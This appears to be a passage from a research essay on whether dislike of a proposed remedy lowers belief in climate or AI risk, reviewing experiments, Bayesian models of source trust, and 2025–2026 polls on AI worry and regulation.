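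Findings that apply to only one party deserve particular caution. Fesenfeld, Beiser-McGrath and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic mapping of climate and environmental framing experiments*, reviewed 121 experiments on whether emphasising different aspects of an environmental issue changes people's opinions. About 92% reported a significant main effect, a suspiciously high share. Of the authors who answered a survey, 80% said they had also obtained non-significant results, but only about half of those had managed to publish them, usually in a paper that also contained significant ones. Rode and colleagues, however, found little sign of publication bias in their own collection, so it is unclear how much to discount this literature as a whole.

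Fesenfeld and colleagues then reanalysed ten American experiments in which a message had seemed to affect Democrats and Republicans differently. In nine of them, the party difference disappeared once they let the message's effect also vary with age, education and other characteristics. In one case, describing a cost in different words had seemed to sway Republicans but not Democrats, but the reanalysis suggested that age might explain the difference. Their method shrinks small effects towards zero, so some of the party differences may be real but smaller than first reported. The same doubt applies to Campbell and Kay's experiments, because they could randomly assign the remedy but not a participant's party or belief in free markets.

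### Does convenience change belief?

In *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024) tested the broader claim that people doubt climate change when doubt suits them. A journal accepted their plan before they collected any data, so it could not reject the study for a disappointing result. They surveyed 4,000 US adults, about 1,600 of whom took part in the comparison of beliefs.

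Half of these 1,600 could either leave a $20 donation with a climate charity or take the money for themselves, and 41% took it. The others could only divide $20 between two climate charities. All participants then got a surprise question about how many climate scientists out of 100 doubt that human activity is the main cause of recent global warming, and could earn up to $4 for an accurate answer. Those who had just taken money from a climate charity had a motive to believe that many scientists have doubts, since that would make their choice look less selfish.

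The people who could take the money guessed 33 on average, and those who could not guessed 36. This small difference is the opposite of what Stoetzer and Zimmermann predicted and could easily be due to chance. Given their confidence interval, the temptation is unlikely to have raised the average guess by even one scientist in a hundred. In another part of the experiment, people who could take the money were no more likely than others to choose to watch a video that played down climate change, with about half of each group choosing it.

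The question could detect political differences, since Republicans in the comparison group guessed 13 points higher than Democrats. Stoetzer and Zimmermann suggest two explanations for their null result. Motivated reasoning may play little part in climate beliefs, perhaps because people don't feel they need an excuse for harming the climate. Or a stronger motive, such as loyalty to one's political group, may outweigh the small one they created.

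People may also have reacted to the experiment in different ways. Most left the donation alone, which may have made some of them feel more committed to the cause. In an exploratory analysis, the temptation seemed to lower the guesses of people who already thought that few scientists had doubts. If it raised other people's guesses, the average would hide both changes.

This counts against the idea that people readily adopt whatever belief is convenient. It is weaker evidence against solution aversion, because nobody in the experiment faced an unwelcome law. The stakes were $20 and mild guilt, while a carbon tax would affect people for years and may offend their principles as well as cost them money.

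### Do people believe more in a problem with a congenial remedy?

Bayes, Molden and Druckman (2025), in *Republicans In the United States Show Greater Support for Climate-Change Adaptation*, surveyed 1,516 Republicans in December 2024 about two remedies for climate change. Mitigation limits climate change by cutting emissions, and adaptation prepares for its effects, for example with stricter building codes. On scales from 1 to 7, support averaged 4.41 for adaptation policies and 4.18 for mitigation policies. The related beliefs averaged 4.47 for adaptation and 4.32 for mitigation.

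People may have expressed more belief alongside the more acceptable remedy because the belief questions differed, rather than because of solution aversion. The adaptation questions asked whether harm from extreme weather was getting worse and whether adapting to it was important. The mitigation questions asked whether climate change was happening, whether humans were causing it and whether reducing it was important. A person can consistently think that storms are getting worse and that humans are not to blame. Everyone also answered the adaptation questions first, so the order could have affected the results.

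The experiment randomly varied the wording of its questions. Half the participants answered questions about adapting to "extreme weather", and the other half answered the same questions with an added statement that human-induced climate change was bringing it on. Leaving out climate change raised the average for adaptation beliefs from 4.34 to 4.60 and support for adaptation policies from 4.23 to 4.59. It had no effect on what people said afterwards about climate change itself.

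Bayes and colleagues reversed Campbell and Kay's approach by keeping the remedies the same and changing the account of the problem. Some Republicans became less willing to support sandbags and building codes when doing so seemed to endorse an account they rejected.

A remedy can also affect belief in a problem by making the problem look hopeful or hopeless, whatever people think of the remedy's politics. A 2011 experiment by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found that frightening messages about climate change reduced scepticism if they presented the problem as solvable and increased it if they did not, but only among people who strongly believed that the world is just. *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), a replication study of that experiment, notes that psychologists disagree about whether fear and solvability combine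 in this way. If they do, a comparison between regulation and green technology could reflect differences in hope as well as in political appeal.

Merely mentioning solutions seems to have little effect. *How does framing influence preference for multiple solutions to societal problems?* describes an experiment in which emphasising that a problem had several causes, effects or solutions hardly changed how severe or urgent people thought it was. However, the messages were not designed to offer people a remedy they would hate.

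### An experiment on AI

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have varied the remedy for AI risk and measured belief in the risk. Existing surveys measure both this belief and support for remedies, but they can't separate cause from effect. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to test whether perceived risk and trust predict support for slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems.

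*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer, because it includes an experiment on regulation. But respondents rated AI as an opportunity or a risk before the experiment began, so it could not have changed their ratings. That order makes sense for studying how prior views of risk affect policy preferences. To test for solution aversion as well, researchers could ask a random half of the respondents about risk after reading about a policy. This would add little expense to a survey that is already planned.

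An experiment designed to test this could give everyone the same statement, for example that a panel of experts puts the chance of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity this century at 10%. One group would then read that the panel recommends a law requiring companies to have a government licence to train the most powerful systems. A second group would read that the panel recommends a market remedy, in which insurers and business customers insist on independent safety audits. A third group would read no recommendation.

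Everyone then answers the main question, which is whether they think the chance is at least 10% *if nobody takes any new measures*. The condition avoids the ambiguity in Campbell and Kay's temperature question. Without it, a person who expects licensing to work could reasonably give a lower estimate. Separate questions should cover how well each remedy would work and whether the participant supports it. The researchers should also test the two descriptions on other people beforehand to check that the remedies sound equally effective.

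The third group, which reads about no remedy, shows which remedy is responsible for any gap between the other two. Suppose that, among people who generally dislike regulation, 50% accept the estimate after reading about licensing and 60% after reading about the market remedy. If 60% of the third group also accept it, licensing has lowered belief, as solution aversion predicts. If only 50% do, licensing has had no effect and the market remedy has raised belief. With only the first two groups, as in Study 2, these cases would look the same.

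*Controversy matters* describes an experiment with this three-part structure. Participants read an opinion article by a scientist about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. The article either gave only information, added a call for legislation to warn the public, or added a call for legislation to regulate and mandate solutions. The experiment measured how credible participants found the scientist. An AI experiment should measure this too, since people may believe a warning less simply because they trust its author less, which need not be motivated reasoning.

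### How many people would it take?

The number of people needed in each group depends on the two percentages that the experiment has to tell apart, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For 50% against 60%, the part in square brackets is 0.25 + 0.24, or 0.49, and the squared difference is 0.01. That gives about 385 people per group, or 1,155 for all three.

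| Shares to tell apart | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 22% and 55% | 31 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 50% and 55% | about 1,560 |
| 50% and 53% | about 4,350 |

The first row is the gap that Campbell and Kay found, and detecting even that would have required more Republicans than they had. The last row is roughly the average effect of the persuasive messages that Rode and colleagues analysed. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed, so the sample size depends largely on how small a gap the study is designed to detect.

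These figures apply if everyone in the experiment dislikes regulation. Recruiting only such people is cheaper, but it leaves open the possibility that licensing lowers everyone's estimate, including the estimates of people who like the idea, because a definite plan is reassuring. To rule this out, researchers need to show that licensing affects opponents of regulation more than supporters. If acceptance falls from 60% to 50% among opponents and stays at 60% among supporters, they need about 760 people for each combination of camp and remedy, or nearly 4,600 for two camps and three remedies. They should measure attitudes to regulation before anyone reads about AI, preferably some days earlier and with questions about other industries, so that the experiment doesn't influence which camp people end up in.

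A null result is informative only if the experiment is large enough to rule out an effect that matters. If two groups of 385 gave exactly the same answers, the confidence interval for the difference would still run from −7 to +7 points. Fesenfeld and colleagues recommend stating the smallest meaningful effect in advance, then testing whether the data exclude it. In a study of AI, someone who considers a 5-point shift important would need larger groups before concluding that solution aversion does not exist.

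The experiment so far tests for bias only among people who dislike regulation, but it should also test those who favour it. A fourth group could read that the panel wants governments to back one leading AI company, so that it can stay ahead of its rivals and set safety standards for everyone. Many people who want AI companies strictly regulated would hate this. If they believed in the danger less than similar people who read about no remedy, they would be showing the same aversion as the opponents of licensing. Those who read about licensing instead could show the opposite bias, finding the warning more convincing because it comes with a call for strict rules.

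## Telling motivated disbelief from reasonable doubt

Even a well-run experiment of this kind could mistake good reasoning for bias. Suppose people believe a panel's warning less when they read that the panel wants AI companies licensed. They may be hoping that the danger is small because they dislike licensing. But they may also have learned what the panel wants, and a warning is weaker evidence if the panel would have issued it whether or not the danger was real.

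### When a warning should not change your mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of this effect. If *H* is the claim that a risk is high and *W* is a warning from some source, then

P(*H* | *W*) = P(*W* | *H*) × P(*H*) / [P(*W* | *H*) × P(*H*) + P(*W* | not *H*) × P(not *H*)]

Imagine two readers who both start out thinking there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. Both think the source would call the risk high 90% of the time if it were high. They differ only about false alarms. One thinks the source would call the risk high 10% of the time if it were low. The other suspects the source of wanting regulation and puts that figure at 80%.

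Of 100 risks like this one, 20 would be high, and the source would correctly warn about 18 of them. The trusting reader expects 8 false alarms among the other 80, so 18 of the 26 warnings would be right and the reader's estimate rises from 20% to 69%. The suspicious reader expects 64 false alarms, so only 18 of the 82 warnings would be right and the estimate rises only to 22%.

Both have reasoned correctly. They disagree about how often the source raises false alarms, an empirical question that its past warnings could help to settle. One person could also move from one estimate to the other. A reader who trusts the panel reaches 69%, then learns that the panel has campaigned for licensing for years. She raises the false-alarm rate to 80% and her estimate falls to 22%, the same drop that solution aversion would produce.

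Writing about climate research in 2019, the political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued that people who want only to be accurate will still react differently to the same evidence if they disagree about which sources are credible, and that observers can mistake them for people defending a favourite conclusion.

One test of a reader's doubt is whether they are equally suspicious of everyone with an interest in the answer. Suppose an AI company says the risk is low, and there is a 90% chance it would say this if the risk were low and an 80% chance if it were not. A reader who saw a 20% chance that the risk was not low should then drop only to 18%. Someone who ignores campaigners' warnings because campaigners want regulation, but drops to 3% after the company's reassurance, is applying two standards unless the company has a much better record. So is someone who dismisses the company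 but takes the campaigners at their word.

### Does a controversial remedy cost a scientist trust?

*Controversy matters* describes an experiment in which readers rated the credibility of an article's author, a fictional scientist called Dr Wilson, on an eight-point scale. When he wrote about flu and called for a law requiring annual flu shots for every American, they rated him 0.38 points lower than when he only described the danger. When he wrote about severe weather and proposed a law restricting coastal development, they rated him 0.26 points higher. Controversial remedies for climate change and marijuana made no detectable difference. With about 200 people in each of the 12 groups, the margin of error was roughly a quarter of a point, so the experiment could have missed a small loss of trust.

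Readers of the flu-shot proposal were also less likely to think Wilson wanted to inform or serve the public, and more likely to attribute the article to his political views. The second reader in the example has the same kind of suspicion. But readers' suspicion depended on the remedy proposed. A compulsory vaccine affects everybody, while few people own coastal land. Readers' own politics did not explain the difference between topics.

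The experiment did not measure belief in the danger, so we can't tell how much a loss of 0.38 points would have lowered it. The AI experiment should therefore separate the warning from the remedy, for example by telling participants that the panel finished its estimate before anyone discussed policy and that a group of legislators later proposed the law. If licensing still lowered belief in the danger, distrust of the panel would be a much less likely explanation.

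### Prior beliefs, party cues and reverse causation

Researchers often test for motivated reasoning by describing the same study as reaching either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion, then checking whether people criticise its methods only when they dislike the result. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that this difference is often not enough to show motivated reasoning. Random assignment shows that switching the conclusion changed people's reactions, but not that their motives were the reason, because the switch also changes how well the result fits what they already believed.

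Prior beliefs can lead readers to judge the same study very differently. Suppose a study is either sound, in which case it gets the right answer, or worthless, in which case its answer is a coin toss, and everyone starts out thinking these equally likely. The study finds that a risk is high. A reader who already thought so with 60% confidence should now put the chance that the study is sound at 55%. A reader who started at 5% should put it at 9%. They will rate the same methods very differently, though neither prefers a particular answer. Both should also become more confident that the risk is high, rising to 82% and 14%, which widens the gap between them from 55 percentage points to 68.

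Tappin and colleagues raise the same objection to experiments that attribute identical information to one political party or the other, because a party's endorsement is itself information, even though it can also arouse loyalty. In the experiment on carbon pricing by Van Boven and colleagues, 39% of Republicans opposed a policy when told that Democratic politicians had proposed it, compared with 21% when told that Republicans had. Among Democrats, 16% opposed it when told that Republicans had proposed it, compared with 7% when told that Democrats had. The proposer's party still made a difference after the researchers controlled for how strongly each person believed in climate change.

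A voter with no time to study carbon pricing can sensibly ask which politicians support it. But the wish to fit in also seems to play a part. Van Boven and colleagues describe a study of a carbon-tax vote in Washington state, in which party endorsements influenced people largely through their beliefs about how fellow partisans would react. The wish to fit in is a motive, but it has little to do with disliking the tax. If the parties ever divide clearly over AI, people could adopt both a low estimate of the danger and an objection to licensing in the same way.

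People may also oppose a remedy because they doubt the problem. This reverse causation is easier to rule out, since experimenters can assign the remedy at random. But random assignment does not rule out distrust, because the remedy itself can cause it.

| Explanation | Why belief and remedy go together | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Different starting beliefs | Sceptics find a surprising warning less credible | Ask for estimates before giving the warning |
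| Distrust of the source | The remedy suggests that the source has an agenda | Have someone else propose the remedy |
| Party cues | People take both opinions from their party | Vary the party and the remedy separately |
| Reverse causation | Doubters see no need for the remedy | Assign the remedy at random |
| Motivated reasoning | People hope that the remedy is unnecessary | Remove the other explanations and see what remains |

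### Thaler's test

Thaler (2024), in *The Fake News Effect*, rules out several of these explanations at once by having participants judge a message that gives no rational clue to whether its source is reliable, although they may like what it says.

Each participant first answers a factual question with a median guess, one they think is as likely to be too high as too low. They then receive one of two messages, that the answer is higher than their guess or that it is lower, and judge how likely the source is to be telling the truth.

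Suppose the source is right with probability *q*. The participant thinks there is a 50% chance that the answer is higher. A source can say "higher" because the answer is higher and it is right, or because the answer is lower and it is wrong. The chance of hearing "higher" is therefore

0.5 × *q* + 0.5 × (1 − *q*) = 0.5

An honest source and a liar are equally likely to say "higher", so the *q* cancels out and hearing "higher" should not change anyone's opinion of the source. The same is true of "lower". Different starting beliefs don't matter, because the message is relative to the participant's own guess. But on a political question, one message is usually more welcome. If people trust that message more, Bayes' rule can't explain the difference.

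They did trust it more. Thaler found this pattern on climate change, gun laws, crime, immigration, gender, racial discrimination and income mobility. He concludes that it helps explain biased beliefs, polarisation and overconfidence. A person who believes welcome messages and dismisses unwelcome ones will drift further from the other side and grow more certain, even if the messages are evenly mixed.

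The climate result need not conflict with Stoetzer and Zimmermann's null result, because Thaler relied on people's existing political loyalties rather than the temptation to keep $20.

Thaler's test depends on people reporting their true median. Suppose someone guesses 30 but privately thinks there is a 60% chance that the answer is higher, and the source is equally likely to be always right or always wrong. This person should think the source is 60% likely to be right if it says "higher", but only 40% likely if it says "lower". If people on each side of politics routinely gave guesses milder than their real beliefs, they would seem biased even without any motive.

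Researchers could adapt the test to AI with a question that has a known answer, such as what share of the experts in a particular survey put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more. An opponent of regulation would probably welcome being told that the share is lower than they guessed. Someone campaigning for a halt might prefer to hear that it is higher, since that would support the campaign, even though nobody wants the danger itself to be greater. The experiment could therefore test whether people in both camps trust convenient messages about AI. To test whether a particular remedy is the reason, researchers would also need to have participants read about different remedies beforehand.

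### Motives that come from arguing

People seldom learn about politics from anonymous messages of this sort. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, wanted a test that used realistic information and varied the order in which people received it. Someone who updates by Bayes' rule should end up with the same belief whatever the order. But a motive can distort how people read information only if they have the motive first.

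Little and Nunnari used real American ballot propositions that had supporters and opponents in both parties. In one experiment, participants learned which party tended to endorse a proposition either before or after reading reasons for or against it. Endorsements from their own party influenced their voting intentions more than twice as much as a reason in favour did. Endorsements did not matter more when they came first, so the researchers found no sign that endorsements had distorted how people read the reasons, though the endorsements' large influence alone could easily be mistaken for motivated reasoning.

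In the other experiment, participants were randomly assigned to argue for or against a proposition. Among those who learned their side only after reading the information, people arguing for the proposition were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than people arguing against it. Among those who knew their side before reading, the difference rose to nearly 12%. About half of the increase appeared during the reading, as those who knew they would argue in favour became steadily more favourable than the others.

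Being assigned a side in a short experiment creates a much weaker commitment than building a career on one. Little and Nunnari tentatively suggest that activists and politicians may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters because they spend so much time arguing. If so, we should worry most about people who argue about AI in public, whichever side they take. The endorsement result offers only limited reassurance, because the propositions did not clearly divide the parties and participants may have had little stake in them.

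### Are some people more resistant to evidence?

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people with certain politics are less open to evidence in general. Some think conservatives are more rigid than liberals, some think the two sides are about equally rigid, and others think people at both extremes are more rigid than moderates. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) brought supporters of all three views together in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a test that they all accept as fair before they see the results.

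The team listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity and rejected any that a member considered flawed or biased. They all accepted only one, which was how far people change their minds when they see evidence. They then wrote pairs of political claims, such as that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents and that state economies do better under Republican governors. Participants saw one claim from each pair, rated its accuracy from 0 to 100, read supporting evidence from a source such as a university, and rated it again. Liberals and conservatives trusted the chosen sources to a similar degree, so distrust of the sources is less likely to explain any difference between the two groups.

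The two studies had 6,181 participants. Depending on the claim, 54% to 68% moved towards the evidence, while 11% to 25% moved away from it. In the first study, liberals moved by 20.4 points on average and conservatives by 17.7. In the second, the averages were 14.7 and 12.8. In the combined data, people one standard deviation more conservative than average moved at most about one point less, and those one standard deviation more extreme moved 1.0 to 1.5 points less.

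The opponents agreed that moderates were the least rigid, that the far right stood out if any group did, and that the differences were too small to be of much practical use. They acknowledged that each camp could still read the results as support for its own theory. Moving less is not always a mistake, and Bowes and colleagues had no standard for how far each person *should* have moved. Some participants may also have moved to please the researchers, and all were Americans answering in 2022. Still, the results don't support dismissing a libertarian's or a progressive's views on AI on the grounds that such people ignore evidence.

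Intelligence is not a dependable guide either. *Bayesian or biased?*, another study by Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, found that after seeing new information, more analytical thinkers held political beliefs closer to those an unbiased Bayesian would have reached. *Sorting fact from fiction* (2026) likewise finds that people with higher cognitive ability are generally better at telling true news from false, but that on some topics ability strengthens motivated judgements. Motivated reasoning was more common on complex topics, and AI risk is complex.

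### What a motive proves

Suppose someone proved that an expert's high estimate of AI risk came entirely from a wish to see the companies regulated. The expert would have given a high figure whatever the facts, so the figure would not be evidence that the risk is high or that it is low. If a source gives a warning 90% of the time whether or not the risk is high, a reader who thought there was a 20% chance of high risk before the warning should still think so afterward. The reader should lower that estimate only if the source warns more often when the risk is low than when it is high.

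Motive matters most when we have to take someone's word. Nobody can easily check a bare estimate of 0.01% or 90%, so it is reasonable to ask what the person giving it stands to gain. But anyone with the right training can check the assumptions behind Tegmark's calculation that a control scheme fails 92% of the time. His support for a ban does not make the calculation wrong, but it is a reason to look harder for mistakes and for evidence he might have left out, because people can mislead by quoting only the true results that help their case.

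We also can't infer from evidence of bias in a group which of its members are biased. Suppose that in the AI experiment, 60% of people who dislike regulation accepted the panel's warning when they read about no remedy, but only 50% did when they read about licensing, and that the researchers had ruled out every explanation except motive. Of every 100 people in the licensing group, 50 would reject the warning, but about 40 of them would have rejected it anyway. If licensing made nobody more accepting, the remedy would be the reason for only one in five of the rejections, so telling a doubter "you only think that because you hate regulation" would be wrong four times out of five.

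AI companies can make more money if the public thinks their products are safe, and organisations that warn about AI's dangers can attract more donations if the public is worried. If a financial motive for making a claim were enough to refute it, we would have to reject both the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe this century and the claim that it won't, although one of them must be true.

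## Checking whether public views of AI risk follow views of regulation

Until someone runs an experiment that varies the remedy for AI risk, opinion polls offer a rougher check on solution aversion. If disliking regulation lowers people's estimate of the danger, opponents of regulating AI should worry less about AI than supporters do. If one party favors regulation much more than the other, its voters should also be much more worried. American opinion on climate change fits both predictions. On AI, opponents of regulation do worry less than supporters, but the parties differ much less in their worry than in their views of regulation.

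### Worry and regulation by party

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, asked 5,023 American adults how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. In a survey of 3,488 people a year later, 52% of all adults were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021 (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

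Those questions don't mention regulation, but the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a survey that asked the same 1,320 adults about both harm and regulation in June and July 2026. The table shows the percentage of each group who gave each answer.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Aged 18–29 | Aged 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative | 41 | 36 | 47 | 30 |
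| Its impact on jobs will be negative | 66 | 50 | 69 | 50 |
| Its impact on privacy will be negative | 74 | 65 | 72 | 64 |
| Its impact on the environment will be negative | 58 | 37 | 67 | 35 |
| I oppose new data centers in my area | 69 | 54 | 70 | 57 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 80 | 58 | 74 | 70 |

The parties are 22 points apart on regulation but only 5 points apart on whether AI will harm the country. The margin of error on a party gap in this survey is about 7 points, so the 5-point gap could be chance. The gaps on jobs and the environment are too large to be chance. Solution aversion could have contributed to them, but Americans were divided by party over the environment before AI became an issue.

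The age groups show the reverse pattern. Young adults are 17 points more likely than pensioners to expect AI to harm the country, yet the two groups hold nearly the same view of regulation. Stronger support for regulation therefore can't explain why the young are more pessimistic. Having more of their working lives ahead of them may be enough to explain it.

Some of the 22-point party gap probably comes from the wording. Annenberg asked what the government *has done*, and Democrats judging a Republican administration have an extra reason to answer "too little". A Vanderbilt University poll even found more support for regulating AI among Republicans (61%) than among Democrats (56%), according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026).

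A Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026 found that Democrats and Republicans differed little on the purpose of AI regulation but widely on its form. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports that 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would put protecting the public before promoting innovation. But six in ten Democrats wanted the US to coordinate with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. An experiment testing for solution aversion among Republicans might therefore work better if the disliked remedy were an international treaty rather than a domestic licence.

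### How far apart should the parties be?

The small party gap in overall worry is weaker evidence against solution aversion than it looks, because so many Republicans also want more regulation. In an earlier Annenberg survey of 1,330 people in February and March 2026, individuals' worry about AI and support for regulation went together. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 83% of those who expected AI's impact to be very negative said the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected it to be very positive.

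We can also use those figures to compare how worried each side of the regulation question was. Of every 1,000 people, about 220 expected a very negative impact, and about 183 of those 220 wanted more regulation. About 650 of the 1,000 wanted more regulation, so 28% of that group expected a very negative impact. Among the other 350, 37 did, or 11%.

In that survey, people who wanted more regulation were 17 points more likely to be very pessimistic, and the parties were 24 points apart on regulation. If party made no other difference, Democrats should have been about 4 points more likely than Republicans to be very pessimistic (0.24 × 17). The actual gap was 6 points, 24% against 18%. The percentages published for Campbell and Kay's temperature question were 33 points apart. Even if opposing regulation lowered belief by that much, the resulting party gap would be only about 8 points. When both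 parties contain many people on each side of the regulation question, the gap between parties is not a precise enough measure to detect the effect or rule it out.

The correlation between individuals' opinions doesn't show which opinion came first. The exceptions are more informative. Nearly half of the most optimistic group, which had only about 90 people, still thought the government had done too little.

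A much larger survey found the same combination of low worry and support for rules. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude AI models, published the answers of 51,993 Americans surveyed by YouGov in November and December 2025. The roughly 6% who used AI every day both at work and at home were less worried than the general public about all 20 harms listed, yet 74% of them wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71% of everyone. They were much less likely to want development slowed or stopped. So seeing less danger in AI seems to go with opposing a halt more than with opposing regulation in general.

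### When opinions of the remedy change

Changes over time offer a better test than a single poll, and two recent ones count modestly against solution aversion.

Between 2024 and 2026, Democrats overtook Republicans in doubting the government's ability to regulate AI. In 2024, with a Democrat in the White House, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence that the US government could regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under a Republican president, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats felt this way, according to the Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). If distrust of the regulator made people play down the problem, Democrats should have become less worried about AI and Republicans more worried. The opposite happened. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about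 AI rose from 46% to 51%, while the share of Republicans fell from 59% to 50%.

The years don't match exactly, and the question was whether regulation would work, not whether people would welcome it. A Democrat who wants strict rules but doubts that this government will deliver them is right to worry more. That worry comes from an ordinary judgement about how tractable the problem is, which fits the figures better than solution aversion does.

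The other change was in opposition to new data centers in people's own areas, which rose from 49% to 61% among the 1,241 people Annenberg interviewed in both of its 2026 surveys, four months apart. The share of them expecting AI to harm the country fell from 42% to 39%, which could be chance. Many people came to oppose construction, but this did not make them more pessimistic about AI. However, people may oppose a nearby data center more because of electricity bills than because of AI, and four months is a short time for beliefs to change.

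### Jobs, misuse and loss of control

People worry about AI for different reasons, and those worries call for different remedies. Someone who fears losing their job may want retraining for workers or a tax on automation, but has no particular reason to want limits on training the most powerful models.

Most of the public's worry is about familiar harms. In Anthropic's survey, 64% were worried about job loss (67% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans). More people were worried about criminal use, surveillance and terrorism than about AI "going rogue". In Pew's June 2026 survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier. Rising concern about AI in polls may therefore reveal little about how likely people think an AI takeover is.

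Questions about loss of control get very different answers depending on their wording. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% of the sample named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. If these people meant what they said about extinction, it is hard to see what could matter more. Some may think that nothing can be done, and others may have been expressing general unease rather than a considered prediction.

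YouGov asked a broader question and found that 41% of Americans, including 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans, were very or somewhat concerned that a technology would end the human race. Of these polls, this one comes closest to a party breakdown on extinction, and the 9-point gap is in the direction that solution aversion predicts. But "a technology" includes nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, so the gap may have nothing to do with AI.

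Some people who don't expect extinction also fear losing control of AI. Wiblin's summary of his interview with Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, lists the belief that AI is fundamentally uncontrollable among the main causes of public anxiety. A proper test would need a poll that breaks this belief down by people's views of regulation, and no poll described here does.

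### Can politics predict who worries?

The research group Clearer Thinking came closer to testing this by asking 403 Americans in October 2025 about 16 concerns. Travis M. reports in *What's scaring people about AI?* that participants read a description of each concern and rated it from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest, job losses ranked fourth, and handing more and more control to AI systems ranked seventh.

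The researchers then averaged each person's 16 ratings and used a regression to see whether 12 characteristics could predict the result. These included age, sex, income, religiosity, knowledge of AI and three measures of conservatism (general, economic and social). Together they explained 8% of the variance, which means that using all 12 to predict a participant's score would make the typical error only about 4% smaller than using none of them.

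None of the political measures had a statistically significant effect. That alone would be weak evidence, because three overlapping measures in one regression can split an effect so that none is significant on its own. The 8% is stronger evidence because it limits how much all three could explain, even combined with everything else in the regression. Conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination, but politics had no notable correlation with any of the other 14 concerns.

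The result makes it unlikely that economic conservatism, the measure closest to a dislike of regulation, strongly lowers concern about AI. But nobody asked participants what they thought of regulating AI itself. The unexplained 92% could include values the survey didn't measure, as well as differences in what people have read and how they use a five-point scale.

### Why people rejected the extinction statement

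Another approach is to ask doubters for their reasons. In 2023 the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside threats like nuclear war and pandemics. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analyses the comments of 342 Americans who disagreed, out of 1,101 recruited online. Two researchers sorted the comments into themes, and a comment could belong to more than one.

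| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

None of the themes covers objections to regulation. The researchers would probably have created one if such objections had been at all common, since they created a theme for the point that AI has no physical body, which only two people made. The closest comment came from someone who thought AI might need some rules, but not "overly strict" ones. Several others rejected the statement while asking for AI to be monitored or controlled.

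One person disagreed because they thought AI would not be a danger as long as it was regulated. This is almost the opposite of solution aversion, since confidence in regulation made the risk seem small.

Still, the comments can't rule out motivated reasoning. Rethink Priorities warns that people may not know the true reasons for their opinions and may invent plausible ones afterwards. Someone whose dislike of regulation had lowered their estimate of the risk would probably say only that AI won't cause extinction. The statement also proposed no law, tax or ban, so it gave people little to object to. More of them might have objected if it had called for a government licence.

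The most common reason, that other things matter more, could reflect factual beliefs or values. Many people wrote that nuclear war or climate change was more immediate, which is a forecast. Others may have cared more about other causes even if they thought the risks were equally likely. A follow-up question asking what they would think if AI were just as dangerous and just as close would help separate the two.

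### What the staff of an AI company expect

If interests shape beliefs about AI, an AI company's staff should differ from other people in ways that suit the company. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares Anthropic's staff with the American public. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the research, reports that 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults answered mostly identical questions in August 2026.

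The groups largely agreed about what AI can do now but disagreed sharply about the future. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. On average, staff thought AI could do 75% of their own work by then, while workers in general said 28%. When the researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, the median result for US growth in 2030 was 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public.

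Self-interest can explain part of this. Anthropic's staff do better if customers and investors expect powerful AI, so they have a reason to believe in it. But workers elsewhere have a reason to believe that a machine can't replace them, so self-interest could be distorting the answers on either side. People who expect AI to transform the world are also more likely to apply for a job at an AI company.

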